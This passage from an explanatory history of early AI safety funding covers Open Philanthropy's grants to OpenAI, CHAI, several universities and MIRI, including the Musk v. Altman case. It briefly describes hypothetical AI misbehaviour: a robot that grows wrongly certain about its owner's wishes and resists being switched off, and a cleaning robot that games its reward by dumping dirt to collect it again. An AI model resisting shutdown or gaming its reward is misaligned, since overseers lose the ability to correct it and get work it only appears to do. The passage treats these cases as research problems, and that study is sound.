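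Open Philanthropy's first $10 million would have been about 30% of the donations OpenAI received in 2017 and 35% of what it spent. This assumes that OpenAI recorded one instalment that year rather than the whole grant. The balance sheet supports this, because OpenAI ended the year with total assets of only $10.5 million, too little to include another $20 million still owed by a funder. Without the instalment, and with the same spending, OpenAI would have finished 2017 with debts about $3 million greater than its assets. Other donors might have stepped in, but OpenAI was spending money nearly as fast as it arrived, and the grant was much more than a token payment for a board seat.

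The grant looks small next to the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had publicly committed in 2015. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had at first planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI, Musk urged them in an email to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and suggested $1 billion. Donors gave far less. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, which matches the tax returns, and it received only another $3,066 in 2021. The $30 million grant was 3% of the sum pledged but nearly 23% of the sum donated. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the proportion of OpenAI's funding that it was providing, but how cautious it was being depends somewhat on whether it was thinking of pledges or actual donations.

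Musk was OpenAI's largest known donor. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million, while Fortune (2025) puts it at around $45 million. OpenAI says it received "less than $45M" from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. If the $38 million figure is right, he supplied 29% of the donations up to 2020. He and Open Philanthropy would then account for about half, with the remaining $65 million coming from other donors. These figures exclude the $10 million Musk gave to FLI.

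### Whether to count it as alignment funding

Counting the full $30 million as alignment funding fairly reflects Open Philanthropy's purpose, but it greatly overstates the amount of alignment research, since most of OpenAI's work was on capabilities.

One could instead divide the grant in the same proportions as the rest of OpenAI's budget. Farquhar's $450,000 would be 1.6% of what OpenAI spent in 2017, which is probably too low given OpenAI's salaries and its growing safety team. Tripling the number of safety researchers and using McAleese's higher cost per head gives $2.7 million, or a little over 9% of the budget. If those shares held for all three years, between $0.5 million and $3 million of the grant paid for safety research, and the remaining $27 million or more paid for other things, mostly capabilities research.

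A proportional split ignores the board seat, though. A director has some influence over the whole budget, not only the part one funder supplied. OpenAI spent $80 million in 2017 and 2018 combined. If Karnofsky's presence had moved a tenth of that from general research to safety, it would have added $8 million of safety work. Moving $30 million would have required shifting 37% of the spending, which seems implausible for one part-time director, but a much smaller shift in the far larger budgets of later years would have been enough. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure whether his presence had this effect, or how large it was.

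The grant is probably best described as an attempt to influence an AI developer for the sake of safety. That purpose makes it part of the history of alignment funding, but adding it to MIRI's budget or to grants for university researchers would be misleading because it paid for something different.

### The objections and Karnofsky's reply

People in the effective altruism community have argued about the grant since it was made. Some thought $30 million was a lot for one board seat, particularly since the money was unrestricted. It was almost three times what Farquhar expected the entire field to spend in 2017, and would have funded MIRI at its 2017 spending rate for more than fifteen years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because small research groups couldn't have absorbed the money quickly and Open Philanthropy was already supporting several of them. The grant's defenders considered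 $30 million a low price for influence over an organisation that might matter so much.

Other critics worried less about the money than about the endorsement. When the largest funder of AI safety gave OpenAI its largest grant in the field and sent its executive director to sit on the board, it signalled to young researchers who cared about the risks that OpenAI was a good place to work. Many did go to work there. Those who worked on safety may have made OpenAI's systems safer, but talented people who joined because of safety and then worked on capabilities may have brought dangerous systems closer. One defender of the grant thought that effective altruists at OpenAI had shortened the time to advanced AI by between six months and three years, and that the money's own effect was tiny by comparison. He still thought the grant had probably been good. He also pointed out that most of these people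 would have worked at OpenAI without it, so the grant accounts for only part of their effect, good or bad.

The most serious charge is that the grant helped speed up the AI race. In 2023, after ChatGPT had set off open competition between the big technology companies, critics argued that even a very small contribution to that race could outweigh any gain in safety at OpenAI. One reply was that if the grant made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, it would be an excellent trade. A critic answered that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up might already outweigh the benefit of a 5% gain in focus, but admitted that he could easily be persuaded of the opposite.

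Such numbers are mostly guesses, but the exchange shows that the two sides disagree about how much the grant accelerated OpenAI, and about how much good a focus on safety can do inside an organisation whose main business is building more capable AI. According to the accounts, the grant covered a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017. Unless other donors would have replaced that money, it probably let OpenAI hire more researchers and use more computing power in its second and third years than it otherwise could have. A longer-term effect is much less plausible. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times everything OpenAI had raised in donations. If Open Philanthropy's money made that investment possible, it more likely did so through OpenAI's early results than through its bank balance.

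On the second disagreement, supporters of the grant pointed to OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. Sceptics noted that the promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the time, while the amount developers used to train their largest models was growing more than fourfold a year. If OpenAI's total grew as fast, a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than a thousandth of its 2027 total. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in 2024. Karnofsky had left the board well before the promise, so the promise is weak evidence about his influence either way.

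Karnofsky discussed the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, and that OpenAI had contributed to both the progress and the hype. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall, calling the question "highly debatable". He credited OpenAI with setting several good precedents, and guessed that if it had never existed, another company would have done similar things with less interest in the risks. He also judged the grant separately from whether OpenAI was good for the world, because much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, but on the most likely readings he did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

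He is partly right to judge the grant separately from the organisation. A board seat can be worth having even at a harmful organisation, and perhaps especially there. But this is a weaker defence of giving $30 million in unrestricted money, which helped OpenAI do whatever it was already doing. His answer also depends heavily on the guess that a less careful company would have taken OpenAI's place, which is the hardest part to test. DeepMind already existed and had its own safety team. Without OpenAI, a more reckless second laboratory might have emerged, or the field might have had only one leader for several more years and been under less pressure to hurry.

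### The board seat and the for-profit company

OpenAI listed Karnofsky as a director in its tax returns for 2017 through 2021, but not for 2022. The returns include people who served for only part of a year (the 2018 return includes Musk, who resigned that February), so Karnofsky left at some point in 2021, after the last year of the grant. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, first appears as a director in the 2021 return.

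Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and a more thorough one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It wanted to know whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI or in its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the leading research groups, and how far the two organisations still agreed about the risks. Its page on the grant includes the plan for this review but no results. Donations to the non-profit fell to $2.7 million in 2020 and almost nothing the year after, which rules out a renewal on a similar scale.

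OpenAI's founders were already discussing a for-profit structure in November 2017, eight months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant. According to Brockman's private notes of a conversation on 6 November, which OpenAI has published, Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp", a company with investors and a stated public purpose, but could also be content with a non-profit. Musk wanted more control. In early 2018, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, he proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board.

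OpenAI says it made the change because by 2017 it clearly needed more capital than donors would ever provide. It decided in 2018 to create a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could earn a return, and announced it in March 2019. Microsoft invested its $1 billion in the subsidiary four months later. Karnofsky was a director throughout, so Open Philanthropy had a voice in the decision, but his vote and arguments are not public.

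The tax returns show that most of the laboratory had moved out of the non-profit by the third year of Open Philanthropy's three-year grant. The charity's expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, while related organisations began to pay much of its staff's salaries. If the third instalment of the grant arrived on schedule in 2019, it went to a charity that spent a third of that amount during the year and finished it with $30.8 million in net assets.

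The board kept formal control over the for-profit arm and used it in November 2023 to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the directors who voted for this. Altman returned within days, and neither of them was still on the board when he rejoined it in 2024. Even at the time, effective altruists disagreed about what the dismissal meant for the grant. Some were glad that people concerned with safety had been in a position to act. Others feared that the directors had made a tactical mistake, and that Altman would either start a less careful laboratory or come back and remove them. This fear proved more accurate. A board vote gave less power than it had seemed to in 2017 once the staff and investors of a large company opposed the board's decision.

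In 2025 OpenAI restructured again and turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. An earlier version of the plan would have sidelined the non-profit's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and OpenAI agreed to about twenty requirements meant to keep the company to its original mission.

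### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued over the same change of direction in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and in August filed a new one in federal court in Oakland against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and others. He and his AI company, xAI, eventually brought 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them before trial, and the case the jury heard in the spring of 2026 centered on two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Fortune (2026) reported.

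Only the first matters for donors. A charitable trust arises, roughly, when someone gives money for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a legal duty to use it for that purpose. If Musk's gifts had created one, OpenAI might have had no right to build an investor-owned business on top of them. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in advance because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her. She found the founders' early emails highly suggestive but not enough by themselves. There was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

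OpenAI asked her to decide the question in its favour without a trial. It argued that, in law, Musk had never given OpenAI any cash. He had given the money to two donor-advised funds and to YC, which then passed it on. YC was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts on behalf of a project that doesn't yet have its own tax exemption. A donor to a donor-advised fund gets an immediate tax deduction because he gives up ownership of the money, and he can then only advise on how it is used. OpenAI cited a 2022 appeal ruling, *Pinkert v. Schwab*, in which a man who had given to a donor-advised fund could not sue it for mismanaging his contributions because he had surrendered both title and control.

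OpenAI's other main argument was that the gifts had no specific purpose attached. It said that a donation for a charity's general purposes is charitable but does not create a trust that the donor can enforce, and that its tax returns and audited accounts had reported no donations restricted to a specific purpose. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier accepted, for the purposes of a preliminary ruling, that Musk had the right to sue. In January 2026 she denied OpenAI's motion and sent the claim to a jury. She thought the evidence was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

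The argument also applies to Open Philanthropy's grant, which was general support and so is covered by OpenAI's statement that it had received no restricted donations. If OpenAI was right about the law, Open Philanthropy had no more legal hold over its $30 million than Musk had over his $38 million, and its protection against OpenAI changing course came almost entirely from Karnofsky's board seat. Open Philanthropy seems to have seen the grant in much this way from the start, which may be why it asked for the seat.

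The jury never ruled on the merits of Musk's claims. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, all nine jurors found that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, so the alleged harm had to fall after August 2021 for the first and August 2022 for the second. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier, and it had some strong evidence. In March 2019 Altman had sent Musk a draft of the press release announcing the for-profit arm, and Musk had asked him to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it.

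Under the instructions on the verdict form, jurors were to stop if they found that a claim had been filed too late, so they did not decide whether a trust had existed or whether OpenAI had broken it. The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk dismissed the result as a matter of timing and insisted that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". His claim goes further than the verdict supports, as would calling the verdict a vindication of OpenAI. The jury's finding was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, said that substantial evidence supported it, and formally adopted it on 20 May.

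Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. He could not do so immediately, because a losing party must normally wait for the whole case to end and the judge had held back several competition claims for a second phase. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary covering the case up to August 2026, reported that she had not yet done so and that Musk had filed no notice of appeal. She had appointed a mediator to try to settle the remaining claims, including OpenAI's counterclaims. An appeal by xAI that reached the Ninth Circuit that summer concerns a separate lawsuit about trade secrets. At the end of November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

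## The grant that launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and other university grants

Seven months before it announced the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for UC Berkeley to open the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives the date as 29 August 2016. CHAI existed to study safety, so this grant, unlike the one to OpenAI, almost certainly counts as alignment funding.

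Stuart Russell led the new centre, and seven other professors joined him. According to Open Philanthropy, they were the Berkeley computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, the Berkeley psychologist Tom Griffiths, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern of Cornell University, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja of the University of Michigan.

### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning was at the top of CHAI's list of possible topics. This method starts with behaviour and infers which reward would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

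Suppose a woman can walk to work along a main road in seven minutes or through a park in ten. A program that observes her starts by treating it as equally likely that she only wants to arrive quickly or that she cares more about a quiet walk. Since people make mistakes, it assumes she picks the route that suits her nine times out of ten. When she walks through the park, the probability that she prefers quiet rises from 50% to 90%, and if she does so again the next day, it rises to about 99%. A robot that plans her other walks could then choose quiet streets without anyone writing a rule about noise.

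The program would reach the same conclusion with the same confidence if roadworks had blocked the main road and it had no record of them. People also act out of habit, misjudge distances and want things that conflict, so the list of topics also included the structure of human values and how to interpret people's inconsistency and limited ability to calculate. CHAI might also study how to learn values from text and video, how to handle goals that depend on vague terms such as "health" or "death", how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over long periods.

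Russell wanted to replace what he called the standard model of AI, in which the designer gives the machine a fixed objective. *Progress Report* (2020) describes CHAI's alternative, a machine whose purpose is to help people get what they prefer. The machine starts out unsure what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence. CHAI researchers expressed this mathematically as an "assistance game", in which a person and a robot both try to get the best outcome for the person, but only the person knows which outcome that is.

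The approach gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off. For example, a robot's plan might have a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot shows its owner the plan and lets her switch it off when the plan is bad, the average rises to 6, because the bad cases are then worth 0 instead of −10.

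The robot gains from waiting for its owner only if it is uncertain whether the plan is good. Russell acknowledged that a robot with badly chosen starting assumptions might become wrongly certain about people's wishes and resist shutdown. He claimed only that CHAI had "taken a bite out of" the problem. The argument also assumes that the owner can recognise a bad plan.

### Why a university centre

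Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would help turn AI safety into an ordinary academic subject. Curious researchers could learn about it and discuss it with others there, and some might then make it their career. Those already working on it could spend more time on it. A well-funded centre at a major university would also make it easier for other computer scientists to see safety as part of their field.

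At the time, Open Philanthropy was studying how earlier philanthropists had built new fields, and it had the impression that the successful ones had very often funded new academic centres. Unsuccessful funders may well have done the same, in which case the pattern gives little reason to expect a new centre to succeed.

The case for Russell himself was stronger. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of his seniority who was more focused on reducing the risks from advanced AI, and it thought he communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field. He could also reach students through his textbook. By his own account, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used it, and the fourth edition, published in 2020, explains the dangers of fixed objectives and covers much of CHAI's technical work.

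CHAI sent most of its papers to selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, because Russell did not want the subject to stay within a small and "cloistered" community. But reviewers at these conferences tend to reward work that fits current research, and some of the problems that matter most for much more advanced systems may not fit.

### The budget

Spread evenly, the grant came to $1,111,110 a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy was therefore covering 56% to 74% of the first-year budget but only about 16% of the later one, so CHAI would need a much larger renewal or other big donors to reach the size Russell had in mind.

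He had a few other sources of money in 2016. FLI was giving him about $340,000 from its grants programme, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, about $280,000. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, was contributing about $1.5 million over ten years, but $150,000 a year pays for only one or two doctoral students. Open Philanthropy understood that most of this money was already allocated or soon would be.

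Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the decision because it didn't expect one until some months into 2017 and knew the grants were very competitive. The application probably failed, since Russell's 2020 report describes gifts as CHAI's primary support, and CHAI didn't hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022, according to his *Progress Report* (2023).

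Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else who might provide that soon. So the grant very probably decided whether CHAI opened in 2016. That claim is much harder to make for the OpenAI grant, since OpenAI already existed and had other backers. The five-year term probably mattered too, because doctoral students need several years of support and a centre with only a year's money would struggle to recruit them.

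### Paying BERI to help

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI, mainly so that it could provide CHAI with support services that universities find hard to buy flexibly. BERI had already helped CHAI with web development and event coordination, and Open Philanthropy thought it might also hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators for CHAI. Part of the money paid for BERI's own core staff.

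The grant was more than a third of what CHAI itself received from Open Philanthropy in a year. Open Philanthropy could have added the money to CHAI's grant instead, so it evidently thought each dollar would achieve more at BERI than at Berkeley for this kind of work.

Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* records another $705,000 over two years for the arrangement, including a year's support for machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired. By then BERI was supplying some of CHAI's research staff as well as its web developers. Open Philanthropy had also thought in 2017 that BERI could plausibly help other academic groups, and it later recommended small grants for BERI to support Dragan's laboratory, a group led by the former CHAI student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and an AI governance programme at Oxford.

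### Testing the forecast

When it made the founding grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that by August 2018, two years later, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, according to at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers.

CHAI almost certainly met the condition about its reputation, which required only one adviser to be impressed. By then its researchers had published papers on assistance games, the off switch and related problems at several leading AI conferences, and one paper had won second place in an award for new ideas at a 2017 robotics symposium.

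The spending condition is harder to check. A rough upper estimate from the money CHAI is known to have had, in millions of dollars a year, looks like this:

| Source | A year's money |
|---|---|
| Founding grant, spent evenly | 1.11 |
| BERI's 2017 grant, if all of it helped CHAI within a year | 0.40 |
| FLI and DARPA, if Russell spread the money over three years | 0.21 |
| Leverhulme Trust | 0.15 |
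| Total | 1.87 |

This is generous, because BERI kept part of its grant for its own staff and Russell had probably used some of the FLI and DARPA money earlier. New centres also tend to start slowly, and Farquhar had warned in his post for AI Impacts that slow hiring at centres such as CHAI would hold back the field's growth in 2017. CHAI probably missed the $2 million mark, so the forecast was probably not met. But CHAI also received gifts from individuals, and a few hundred thousand dollars from them could change this conclusion.

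CHAI had probably passed the mark by September 2020, when Russell counted roughly 25 doctoral students and a staff of five. Under Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the professors of two other Berkeley projects, each student cost about $90,000 a year, including a share of the professors' time. At that rate, 25 students would cost about $2.3 million a year before any staff, though fellowships covered part of the cost for some students.

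### Part-time safety research at Stanford, Berkeley and Montreal

In 2017 Open Philanthropy began paying well-known machine learning researchers to spend part of their time on safety. Its grants to Stanford, Berkeley and Montreal totaled $5.2 million over four years. This was slightly less than CHAI's founding grant and about an eighth of the roughly $40 million that Karnofsky reported for AI in 2017. Open Philanthropy hoped these researchers would train younger ones and help establish the field, as well as produce results.

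Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists a grant of $1,337,600 from July 2017 to July 2021. The grant supported three graduate students and the fifth of his research time that Liang planned to spend on AI alignment. His possible topics included protecting machine learning systems against inputs designed to fool them, checking that a system has been implemented correctly, and building systems that can detect their own uncertainty. He was also interested in letting people explain their goals to a system through ordinary-language dialogue instead of writing a reward function.

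Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed the proposal. Both reviews were largely positive, and more favourable than those MIRI's research had received the year before. But the advisers disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about parts of the proposal. Open Philanthropy did not require Liang to follow a fixed agenda. Dewey had been sceptical of one line of research until Liang persuaded him it was likely to be useful, and Open Philanthropy thought it might change its mind again.

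The Berkeley grant of $1,450,016 supported four graduate students, along with Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who would each spend about a fifth of their time on the project. Levine and Dragan's *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* traced the main long-term danger to the usual way of building AI systems, in which an engineer specifies an objective and the system optimises it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for every gram of dirt it picks up could earn more by emptying its bag on the floor and picking up the same dirt again. The researchers planned to study how badly specified objectives produce bad behaviour in robots, including behaviour that is hard to notice.

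The results of this grant are hard to separate from CHAI's. Dragan was a co-investigator at CHAI, which is part of the Berkeley AI Research laboratory. In 2018 she, Levine and Sid Reddy published a method for inferring from people's behaviour what they believe about how the world works. This helps with the weakness in the walking example, because a program that allows for people's mistaken beliefs is less likely to infer the wrong goals. Russell listed the paper among CHAI's outputs.

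In Montreal, Open Philanthropy gave $1.6 million to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University, according to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). It chose Bengio largely because many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies, and if they took safety seriously, they would bring that concern with them.

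The institute already had plenty of money, so Open Philanthropy mainly stood to gain more attention to AI safety there. In a forum discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been dismissive of the issue three years earlier and thought that an FLI conference in 2017 had changed his mind. Another gave much of the credit to David Krueger, a graduate student who ran safety meetups at the institute. If they were right, Bengio was interested before the grant.

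All these grants carried the risk that professors would continue their existing research and call it safety, since topics such as robustness and uncertainty were already common in machine learning. Open Philanthropy planned to talk to Liang in depth about every six months, and to Bengio after six months and then once a year. Its advisers had reservations about parts of Bengio's plan, and Open Philanthropy expected not to renew his grant if he spent half or more of the money on work it did not find particularly promising. This test was lenient, but a stricter one might have driven away a researcher who had only just become interested in safety.

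Open Philanthropy continued to support all three groups. In 2021 it recommended $1.5 million over three years for Liang's research, about 50% more per year than before, again hoping to build a pipeline of younger researchers. It also recommended $2 million over two years for safety research at the Montreal institute, now called Mila, and funded a $237,931 project there on whether AI systems could be conscious and matter morally. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records $775,000 for Dragan's laboratory in February 2025. These later grants suggest that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, which is weaker evidence of good research than an independent assessment would be.

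Some of its other later grants to Stanford and Berkeley instead paid for tests of AI agents' abilities. A $2.9 million grant supported a test of how well agents can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and a grant of about $740,000 supported a test of how well they can do software engineering.

### What CHAI has produced, and the 2021 renewal

Open Philanthropy had justified funding CHAI mainly by the people it would bring into the field, and some evidence suggests that it did so. Attendance at its yearly workshop grew from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when the event moved online. Just over half of the 2020 participants reported that the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. Russell said that the committee that admits students to Berkeley's AI laboratory had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI, but he gave no numbers.

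Several former students found influential jobs. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, and Rohin Shah joined DeepMind. CHAI deserves only part of the credit for some of them. Sadigh finished her doctorate in 2017, soon after the centre opened, and Fisac first became interested through a course Russell taught before the grant. Shah is the clearest example of successful field-building, because he switched from programming languages to AI safety when he joined CHAI in 2017.

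Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, counted 54 papers by CHAI researchers between July 2020 and December 2021, and student researchers published another 32 in the year to April 2023. The centre's publication lists cover much more than alignment, including a widely used test of language models' general knowledge and a method for diagnosing hepatitis B. Counting papers would therefore exaggerate how much alignment research the grants produced.

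In one of the results most relevant to safety, CHAI researchers and their colleagues found a simple way to beat programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. Russell called the strategy silly and said no person would fall for it. The result showed that a system can perform superbly in ordinary play and still have a serious weakness that nobody has noticed.

It is less clear whether anyone will build advanced AI the way CHAI recommends. Russell wants systems that people can prove to be safe. He argued in 2023 that large language models made this more urgent, because nobody knows the principles by which a trained network works. But the same ignorance makes it very hard to prove anything important about these models, and companies that have invested heavily in them have little reason to switch to a different design. CHAI's work may still help if its methods for handling uncertainty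 about people's wishes can be adapted to these models.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021, before the first five years were over, and more than doubled the yearly amount. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists $11,955,246 over five years, or $2.4 million a year, to expand research and student training. That yearly amount alone exceeded the $2 million in the original forecast, but it was about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had once thought the centre could use.

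The published sum for the renewal includes a change that Open Philanthropy made in April 2024. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total support at just over $17.1 million in June 2022. Subtracting the founding grant and a $200,000 supplement recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* leaves about $11.35 million for the renewal at that time, so the change probably added about $600,000. The $17.1 million total does not seem to include the money that reached CHAI through BERI.

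By then, according to EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CHAI just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds had given a little more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 95% of the money from these three sources. In 2023 Russell still described CHAI as relying on gifts from independent donors. If the five-year renewal ran from the date of the award, it ended in January 2026, and CHAI has since needed savings or new gifts to replace its largest known source of income.

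## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge. It could check the reputations of professors such as Russell and Bengio with their colleagues, but MIRI worked outside academia, on mathematics that few other people studied. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 after a long and mostly unfavourable review, then promised another $3.75 million in October 2017.

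### Logical uncertainty

Most of the research in the 2016 review concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. One reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), gave the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, which nobody knows. A sensible person would give it about a one in ten chance of being a 7. Traditional probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because the definition of pi already settles the digit. The probability must be either 0 or 1, and someone who can't do the calculation can't tell which.

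A theory that allows the answer of 10% must still be logically consistent. The digit can't be both a 7 and a 3, so the probabilities of the ten possible digits should add up to 1. The theory should also account for patterns. Someone who has seen millions of digits of pi, in which each value appears about equally often, should expect the same of later digits even without a proof. MIRI wrote one paper on each requirement: "Inductive Coherence" on logic and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" on patterns. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), wrote that neither algorithm was particularly interesting by itself, but that the simplest methods for meeting the two requirements surprisingly conflicted.

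Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI then found a way to meet both, which they called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in "the digit is a 7" pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If shares in all ten digits cost 90 cents together, for example, a trader could buy one of each and be sure of gaining 10 cents. If such mistakes continued, a trader could exploit them for unlimited profit, so they must eventually fade away.

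MIRI studied algorithms like these to understand what good reasoning is for any agent with limited time to think. The algorithms are far too slow to be practical, and MIRI didn't expect anyone to build an AI from them. An advanced AI would often need to guess what a program will do without running it, and the program might be a new version of itself. Soares described the whole problem of AI as a case of logical uncertainty. In his description, a function takes the AI's next action and returns how good the world will then be, and the AI has to find an action that scores highly without being able to calculate the function.

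Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety, later summarized MIRI's case in his own words. People may be unable to correct a very capable system once it is running, and even a small design mistake could be catastrophic. Designers without a satisfying account of how a system should reason will probably make many mistakes. Agent foundations was MIRI's attempt to provide that account in advance.

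### Five results and twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work and received five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty. The other, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, since a grant would mainly allow MIRI to hire more people like them. This also avoided older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who would judge the work.

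Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt served as technical advisers. Each of the four written papers received a detailed review from two of them. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. At the end, the advisers met for a day with Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, the main investigator for the grant.

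MIRI considered the fifth result, logical induction, its best. MIRI had not yet written it up, and it asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews, but no outsider assessed it.

Outside reviewers differed widely on how hard the work was. The reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper thought that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One reviewer of the paper on learning patterns said that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". A second reviewer of that paper thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. This reviewer also found several gaps in MIRI's proof but suspected that it could be repaired.

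Several reviewers doubted that the results would apply in practice. One professor pointed out that the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" takes doubly exponential time, so the number of steps grows extraordinarily fast. Another found it strange, "if not self-defeating", to assume unlimited computing power when studying a problem that exists only because computing power is limited. Soares answered that earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so even a very slow method that could be computed was progress.

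The advisers cared more about safety. One expected future AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped, so the paradoxes of systems that prove theorems about themselves would hardly matter. Another gave double Q-learning as an example of research that seemed more promising. Q-learning, a popular reinforcement learning method, systematically overestimates how good its situation is, and a reasoning system with the same fault might be overconfident. Researchers had recently developed double Q-learning to correct this, and it also improved the performance of modern systems. Advisers who thought this way wanted to find and fix faults in existing systems, whereas MIRI wanted a theory that would apply to systems nobody had built yet.

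Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that agent foundations research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might support. It was especially tentative about the second conclusion because some advisers thought versions of the research programme could be very valuable. But the advisers strongly agreed that the programme was particularly unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The leading AI systems since then have all come from deep learning, so this objection looks stronger now than in 2016.

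The advisers judged the reviewed work comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison was embarrassing because MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. But the five results were a selection that favoured recent recruits, so the comparison doesn't measure everything MIRI got for its money. Soares counted ten papers directly related to MIRI's research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

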